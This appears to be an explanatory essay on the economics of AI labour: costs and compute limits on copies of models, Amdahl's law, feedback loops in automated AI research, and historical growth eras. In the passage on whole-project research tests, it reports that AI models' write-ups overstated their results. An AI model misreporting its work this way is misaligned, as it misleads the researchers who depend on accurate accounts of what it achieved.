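At first the firm does best by leaving 10 percent of the work to people. After the price falls 64-fold, it does best by leaving 2.5 percent. That fall would take about 20 months if the price dropped 13-fold a year, or a little over three years if it dropped 71 percent a year.

Li and colleagues describe partial automation as often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In this example, that is true only if prices stop falling, because each further fall shrinks the human share, though the share shrinks much more slowly than the price. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) suggests that the costs of current agents rise in a similar way. On 108 long tasks using ordinary computer programs, agents made substantial partial progress, but finishing the remainder would take disproportionately more tokens.

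### How many copies the world's chips could run

The cost of running a copy matters less if there are too few chips to run many copies. The figures Restrepo cites seem to make this a severe limit. If the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and matching one brain takes 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, they could run the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains.

The stock of chips is now larger than that. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated it at the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and projected 100 million by the end of 2027. Steady growth between those figures gives about 40 million at the end of 2026. If computing capacity has instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the number is closer to 80 million. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations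 a second, so 40 million of them perform 4 × 10²², which is still enough for only 40,000 to 4 million brains.

The larger error is in the divisor, the computing power assumed per worker. Epoch AI instead estimated how many tokens a day's work requires. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to one million tokens, which is 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers. A second method compared tokens with the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, and gave 80 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, which is less than Restrepo assumes, gives about 100,000.

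The gap arises because GPT-5 needs far fewer operations than a brain for the same work. It uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a day's work takes between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours, which is 6 to 360 times as many. Much of what a brain does, such as controlling muscles and keeping balance, does not help it debug a program. The comparison also covers only tasks that the model can do, since there are others it cannot do with any number of tokens.

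| Basis | Workers or copies |
|---|---|
| Restrepo's figures for computing and brains | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips at the end of 2026, same range for brains | 40,000 to 4 million |
| OpenAI's chips in 2025, measured by tokens | 7 million |
| All chips at the end of 2026, at the same rate per chip | about 580 million |
| Chips built from 2025 through 2027, leading models | 33 to 171 million copies at once |
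| The same chips, running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion copies at once |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* and from Li and Bye. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, so the leading models would supply the same hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and DeepSeek's model would supply the same hours as 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

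These totals assume that every chip runs agents. If only a fifth do, the leading models would supply as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million people. An hour from a copy may be worth more or less than an hour from a person, depending on the copy's speed and how much of its work is usable, so the totals measure capacity and not the number of jobs at risk.

### Memory, power and money

Memory is currently the main physical limit. A copy needs fast access to the model and to a record of its work so far, and a chip can't use its full processing speed while it waits for data. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that measure, compared with 2.6-fold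 when counting operations alone.

The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12 percent of advanced processor manufacturing. Chip companies could therefore get more processors by using manufacturing capacity that now serves phones and laptops, but more memory and packaging will require new factories. Agents make the shortage worse because they reread their own earlier work at every step. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents already use about five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models.

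Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage would keep prices above running costs, and copies would go to the users who pay most. Software and finance would get them before data entry, so some lower-paid workers would keep their jobs for longer even if AI could do their work.

Electricity costs little per worker. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 such chips implies that each uses about 2.3 kilowatt-hours per working day, which costs 23 cents at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the estimate's low end of 400,000 workers, the cost would be about $4 each. Total power demand is more of a constraint. Forty million H100s would draw 56 gigawatts, more than a tenth of average American electricity use. Newer chips need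 less power for the same work, but someone still has to build the power stations and grid connections.

Money could also become scarce. American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Three more doublings would take it to 11 percent, about half of everything the country now invests. Much of the recent growth in computing has come from companies buying more chips, and spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

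Revenue may set a limit sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $105 billion a year. Li and Bye calculate that if revenue kept growing fivefold a year, leading developers would earn roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That is well short of the $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion that running copies on all the chips could bring in at today's prices. If customers paid $1 trillion for all the hours the copies could work, the price of a copy would fall from $50 an hour to between $9 and $19. Employers would then have more reason to replace people, but investors would have less reason to pay for the next generation of chips, because the price might not cover the estimated running cost of $14 an hour.

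### How long cost could delay replacement

Cost no longer stops employers from replacing people with AI on short office tasks, provided they have enough of these tasks to justify the set-up. For long tasks that AI can do but only at ten times the human price, current trends suggest a delay of one to two years. A thousandfold gap would take three to six years to close. Where people earn a twentieth of an American wage, AI has to become 20 times cheaper still, which adds only 14 months to two and a half years at the same rates.

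The limited supply of computing power also delays replacement. About 3.5 billion people work worldwide. If copies of leading models supplied the hours of 28 to 140 million people at the end of 2027 and capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would match the world's workforce three and a half to five years later. The computing power of newly sold chips has recently grown at that rate, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Cheaper models could reach that point sooner if they were good enough, while robots would take longer because their bodies must also be built.

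All of these estimates assume that prices keep falling, which Thompson and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware contributed only a factor of 45. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year around 2000 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The fall in prices therefore depends heavily on algorithms, which also have theoretical limits, although nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to reaching them.

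Cost would stop replacement permanently only if prices levelled off while AI was still more expensive than people. This could happen for tasks that need extraordinary computing power, but it looks unlikely for most work on a computer, where the gap is already small or gone. Human checking is a more durable cost. In the office example, people using Gemini still work about a quarter of the original time. However cheap the model becomes, that share will fall only if the AI makes fewer mistakes or employers trust other machines to find them.

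## Whether faster thinking speeds up research and invention

Most of the limits described so far come from gaps in knowledge. Electricians keep their work because nobody has found a way to automate it, and AI copies cost what they do partly because nobody has found better algorithms. Research could remove these limits, and a large workforce of fast AI researchers might remove them one after another. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, extra output already funds extra research, but growth picks up only gradually if research keeps responding as it has in the past.

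### What one slow step does to a project

Suppose it takes 300 days to develop a new battery. Scientists spend 270 of those days reading, designing, programming and analysing results, and the other 30 charging and discharging test cells. If AI does everything except the testing 100 times as fast, the 270 days shrink to 2.7. Testing still takes 30 days, so the project takes 32.7 days, about a ninth of the original time.

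The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer processors in 1967. If a fraction p of the work goes k times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole project as

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k).

With p at 0.9 and k at 100, the result is 9.2, and no value of k can raise it above 10.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
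| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, widening the range of steps it can do matters far more than making it faster still.

The law describes how long one project takes. A laboratory with thousands of copies could also run many projects at once, if it bought enough test equipment, and produce far more than ten times as many results a year. But if each project needs the result of the one before, ten projects will still take at least 300 days. The law also assumes that the slow step stays the same length, but researchers with almost unlimited time to think might simulate a thousand designs and find a test that takes only a week.

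In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones similarly treats AI's effect on a field as dependent on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. According to newer estimates by Jones and co-authors, reported in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity. By Amdahl's law, these would be the maximum gains if the remaining work took up about 7 percent of the effort in computer science and 25 to 33 percent in chemistry and biology.

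### The equation for new ideas

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed amount of work. Over a whole field, the work needed for each advance tends to grow because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Economists describe this with the equation

growth rate of ideas = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas (measured by the productivity they make possible), and θ is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. A hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for it. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

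The standard estimate for the whole economy corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 3. With these values, each time productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. If research effort grows steadily, ideas grow λ/β times as fast as effort does. This ratio, called the return to research, is one third here.

Suppose AI increases the research workforce a hundredfold once, and the workforce then grows at its old rate. Discoveries would at first come a hundred times as fast, but the easy ones would soon run out. With the numbers above, technology would eventually be about 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and would improve no faster than before. This is a level effect, an enormous but one-time gain. For technology to keep accelerating, the research workforce's growth rate would have to keep rising.

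The equation also treats research effort as a quantity, which is questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that models of this kind imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, which doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do.

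Large numbers of copies must also work together. Alex Imas and co-authors, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, distinguish a threshold for competence in individual tasks from a threshold for coordination within firms. Better performance at tasks such as coding and mathematics could change wages and prices gradually without changing the structure of industries much. Once AI agents can coordinate well enough, employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly. In the equation for ideas, better coordination would raise λ. If λ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up discovery 40-fold instead of tenfold.

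### When AI that improves AI accelerates by itself

AI research is unusual because its product can do more AI research. If someone finds an algorithm that needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, and those copies can look for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that older technologies have had similar loops, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips. But that loop also needed human engineers, whose number grew slowly.

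Suppose AI does all the research on AI algorithms, and the number of copies rises in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and for progress to accelerate, the larger workforce must more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

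The table assumes that λ is 1, that the number of chips stays fixed and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Return to research | Second doubling takes | Third | Fifth | Time for all five (32-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 years | 16 years | 256 years | 341 years |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |

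Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation from self-sustaining acceleration. It calls AI research automatable when AI can make advances at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips.

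AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research, how much more research effort better AI provides, and how much better AI becomes when its algorithms get more efficient.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, to measure AI's abilities. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms has been worth about 4.5 points on the index. The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. With that return, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15 percent per point.

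Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI coding tools had little clear benefit, so productivity grew by about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

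This result could easily change in either direction. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and it applies only to people's work. If salaries make up a third of the cost of AI research, as one of their sources suggests, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by about 59 percent, or 3 percent per index point. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate would lower the threshold from 15 percent per point to about 7 and reverse the conclusion. Research inputs have probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six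 months.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent per point, the product is 0.56. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it.

### Loops through money and other industries

More capable AI also earns revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such economic loops together with loops between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 and economic loops totalling 0.5 could produce acceleration together, although neither could alone.

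In one simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but that is far from certain. The simulation assumes fully automated software research from the start, and the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about how quickly the last tasks become automatable. Reinvesting the economic gains is also slow, because building chip factories and power stations takes years.

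Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in most other work. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, perhaps because AI lacks data on nursing or management. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in both. Software and mathematics would then progress rapidly, while jobs where success is hard to measure would change much less.

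Bottlenecks can also arise inside AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at improving, and then progress slows.

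### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a growing workforce of copies can keep progress accelerating on a fixed number of chips. If it can't, the copies will spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using the elasticity of substitution σ. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data include staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of the compute each company used. σ is high if companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper.

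Whitfill and Wu's basic model measures compute in operations. In that model, a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per employee. This elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. Their other model measures how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest AI models, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

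The two models differ because the largest AI systems grew so quickly. A company might have 100 researchers and enough compute to run ten full-size experiments a year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the company buys ten times as much, but its newest AI system is also ten times as large. Each researcher now has ten times as much compute when it is measured in operations, as if the company had replaced people with computing. But the company still runs ten full-size experiments a year, at the same cost per experiment, so compute measured in experiments hasn't changed.

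The outcome then depends on whether AI researchers need full-size experiments. If AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion depends on σ. When σ is above 1, the condition is the one given earlier, that λ exceeds β. When σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone would then already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

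The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which is the input that the second model is about. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the years. The basic model's estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different calculation, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1.

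Researchers can avoid full-size experiments if small ones predict the full-size results. A lab that can learn enough from experiments a thousandth as large can run a thousand times as many. If this factor stays constant, Whitfill and Wu's conclusion does not change, but AI that kept getting better at drawing lessons from small tests would loosen the limit. But some improvements work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small tests would miss much of that gain. Researchers may have found improvements of this kind because they expected ever more compute, and may look for different ones if compute stops growing.

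Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If final training runs stay at about that size while the supply of chips keeps growing, companies can run more full-size experiments each year, which weakens the limit in Whitfill and Wu's second model. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so thinking alone may not produce better algorithms.

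### What AI contributes to AI research now

AI already does a lot of the routine work. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and choosing well between options is only part of having a new idea.

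AI models have done worse in tests of whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully match it. The test used only one invention, and a different one might have given quite different scores.

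*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure in two case studies. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The paper's authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

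These results suggest that the weak links in AI research are now choosing what to try and judging what the results mean. They give less evidence about how long these weak links will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the compute and algorithms behind AI would together grow three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

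Nobody outside the AI companies has a good figure for the share of research that AI has sped up, the p in Amdahl's law. As a first step, Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far today's systems automate each one. AI companies have better data but keep much of it secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying it could help competitors. Since September, Anthropic has published some measures of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute.

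Progress may also be getting more expensive. EconoTimes describes a chart by Seb Krier in which each billion dollars of AI spending bought 6.58 points on an index of AI capabilities in 2024 but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. We would expect such a decline if ideas are getting harder to find. But spending has grown so quickly that total progress may not have slowed, and each point on the index doesn't necessarily represent an equal advance.

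### Where checking is cheap and where it is not

AI agents have made the most progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. An optimisation problem comes with a score, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that raise it. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They expect that many parts of mathematics could also speed up early, because results there are easier to verify.

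In most sciences, checking a new idea takes an experiment. If AI doubled the number of promising battery designs but the laboratory had the same test equipment, the extra designs would have to wait to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. The wave is still a forecast by people who build such systems.

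The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that the need to check AI's work will limit its benefits in most skilled jobs. Computers and the internet sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could usually trust the results. A spreadsheet's arithmetic was reliable even if its data was bad. AI produces finished-looking work that can be wrong in plausible ways, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check it. Frey calls this extra work a verification tax. In a field study he cites, an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 percent more productive because their tasks were standardised and easy to judge. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 percent slower with AI, largely because they spent time writing instructions, waiting and correcting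 mistakes.

The programming result is from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's tools. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though people may overestimate such gains. The argument behind the verification tax has held up better than the programming example. If checking the work takes a fifth as long as doing it, AI can make a person at most five times as productive, even if it produces the work instantly.

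Frey's conclusion depends on people continuing to do the checking. Computers already check proofs and run tests on code, and AI can review some of the rest, though unevenly. EconoTimes reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick had AI critics and fact-checkers review projects made with Claude Fable 5.2. The AI reviewers found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick still had to judge whether the work was too long, repetitive or unappealing. Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

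AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine in how easily its results can be checked. A computer can measure within hours whether a new algorithm trains a small model faster, but finding out whether it helps a leading model, or makes that model behave worse in ways no benchmark detects, takes much more compute and judgement. Copies are therefore likely to speed up the measurable parts of AI research first. Frey raises the risk that firms will respond to AI by hiring and training fewer junior staff. If they do, people able to judge the less measurable parts could become scarcer just as there is more for them to check.

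## What the farming, industrial and electrical transitions show

The world economy last entered a new growth era with the Industrial Revolution, so the only examples of such a switch are historical. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits a curve to estimates of world output over two million years, and needs only three eras of steady growth to describe them, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth era outpaced ours by a similar factor, the world economy would double every few weeks.

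### The growth eras and what they predict

About 10,000 protohumans lived by hunting and gathering two million years ago, and their number had grown to about 4 million by the time farming began. That is a doubling roughly every 250,000 years, according to Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. The 1998 paper gives similar doubling times for hunting and farming but a much shorter one for industry.

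| Era | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum | Speed-up | Doubling time, 1998 paper | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 6.3 years | 144-fold |
| Forecast for the next era | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold | 9 to 16 days | 144- to 246-fold |

The forecast of a week to a month doesn't follow from the 15 years in the same column. Fifteen years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Starting from 6.3 years gives 9 to 38 days, which matches, so Hanson seems to have used the figure from the longer paper. Finney (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reproduces an essay in which Hanson explains why he has two figures. Hanson thinks the economy is still partway through a slow switch to industry, and that its doubling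 time will eventually fall from 15 years to about six. But the 60-fold jump assumes a doubling time of 15 years, since 900 divided by 15 is 60. Used consistently, the 15-year figure gives three weeks to three months, and the 6.3-year figure gives 9 to 16 days.

The six-year figure fits recent growth poorly. It implies growth of almost 12 percent a year, and Hanson's curve puts the midpoint of the switch in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7 percent a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. Three weeks to three months is therefore the better reading of Hanson's pattern.

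Even that range depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four steadily growing economies, which fits the data almost as well. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years, and four years would mean growth of 19 percent a year. He tested both curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output actually rose 37-fold, compared with a forecast of 35-fold from the simple sum and 22-fold from the curve he prefers.

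Two jumps are also very few to generalise from. If a third jump comes and the same process determines the size of all three, the chance that its size would fall between the other two is only one in three. The date is no easier to predict. Hanson counts nine doublings of output in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next era overdue. He gets a date of around 2075 by instead comparing the industrial era with an earlier one in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times.

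### Steady eras or continuous acceleration

The same history can be read without any eras. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that everyone can use an invention once someone has made it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. Population growth should then be proportional to population itself:

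population growth rate = g × population ÷ (1 − α),

where g is each person's contribution to the growth of technology and α is the weight of labour in production. Growth that follows this rule has no eras. It speeds up all the time, and farming and industry are just stretches of one curve.

Kremer tested the rule on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The table compares his estimates with doubling times calculated from that half-point relationship.

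| Period | Population, millions | Actual doubling time | Doubling time by Kremer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 1,200 years | 8,400 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 years | 1,400 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,600 years | 620 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 years | 390 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 years | 240 years |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 130 years | 120 years |
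| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 67 years | 60 years |

The rule works well after 1750 but badly before it. The 92 percent figure is high mainly because growth was close to zero for thousands of years, and even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms when growth is that low. Hanson's steady doubling time of 900 years doesn't describe the farming millennia well either, because population growth was fast in the last thousand years BC, slowed down for the next thousand and then sped up again.

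Kremer has a second test, which doesn't need growth rates. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, and they did. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or bone needles. The last people on Flinders Island had died out. The probability that the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance is 1 in 24. That is decent evidence for a link between population and invention, though the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farm.

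Roodman applied the idea of continuous acceleration to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, so that events like the Black Death could push output off its trend for centuries. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had drawn a similar curve for population, which became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date apparently chosen as a joke. The growth rate of world population has instead fallen by half since its peak in 1968.

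Roodman checked where the model fails. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even when he fitted the model to all earlier data. This suggests that the nineteenth century was a real break from the model's curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Hanson's preferred curve also overpredicts recent growth.

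### How much the ancient figures can bear

The two readings rest on largely the same population estimates, so they are not independent. Kremer took his figures after 10,000 BC mainly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. DeLong (1998) used the same population series to estimate world output, and Hanson fitted his eras to DeLong's estimates. Most people lived close to subsistence before about 1800, so estimates of world output for that period reflect little more than population size.

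*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) calls most of the pre-1500 figures in McEvedy and Jones's population atlas little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave more than a third of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their world total for the year 1 by saying it fitted an "exponentially rising curve". Any steady exponential growth that these figures show in the farming era therefore partly reflects that assumption.

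This weakens Hanson's case more than Kremer's. Kremer points out that filling gaps with steady growth should make acceleration harder to find, and he still finds it. He gets similar results from three other sets of estimates, although such estimates are often based partly on one another. It is fairly safe to say that growth was extremely slow before farming, somewhat faster after it and far faster after 1800. But the data cannot show whether the farming era had a characteristic growth rate, and without one the 60- and 250-fold jumps lose much of their meaning.

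The choice between the two readings matters less for copied labour than it might seem. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible growth models allow for ideas getting harder to find, so they predict no rise in growth since 1880. In these models, growth accelerates only if more output leads to more people. In Karnofsky's account, copies would restore that loop. Kremer's history therefore supports the claim that growth would accelerate if copies were good enough substitutes for human workers, but it has no bearing on whether they will be.

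### How abrupt the Industrial Revolution was

Growth rose slowly during the Industrial Revolution, although it looks like a vertical line on a chart covering ten thousand years. Older estimates put British productivity growth at 0.2 percent a year before 1800 and 1.3 percent between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the growth estimates for these decades. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) puts productivity growth at only 0.3 percent a year between 1780 and 1830. If growth during the revolution was slower, Britain must have been richer at the start than the older estimates implied, so some of the growth must have come earlier.

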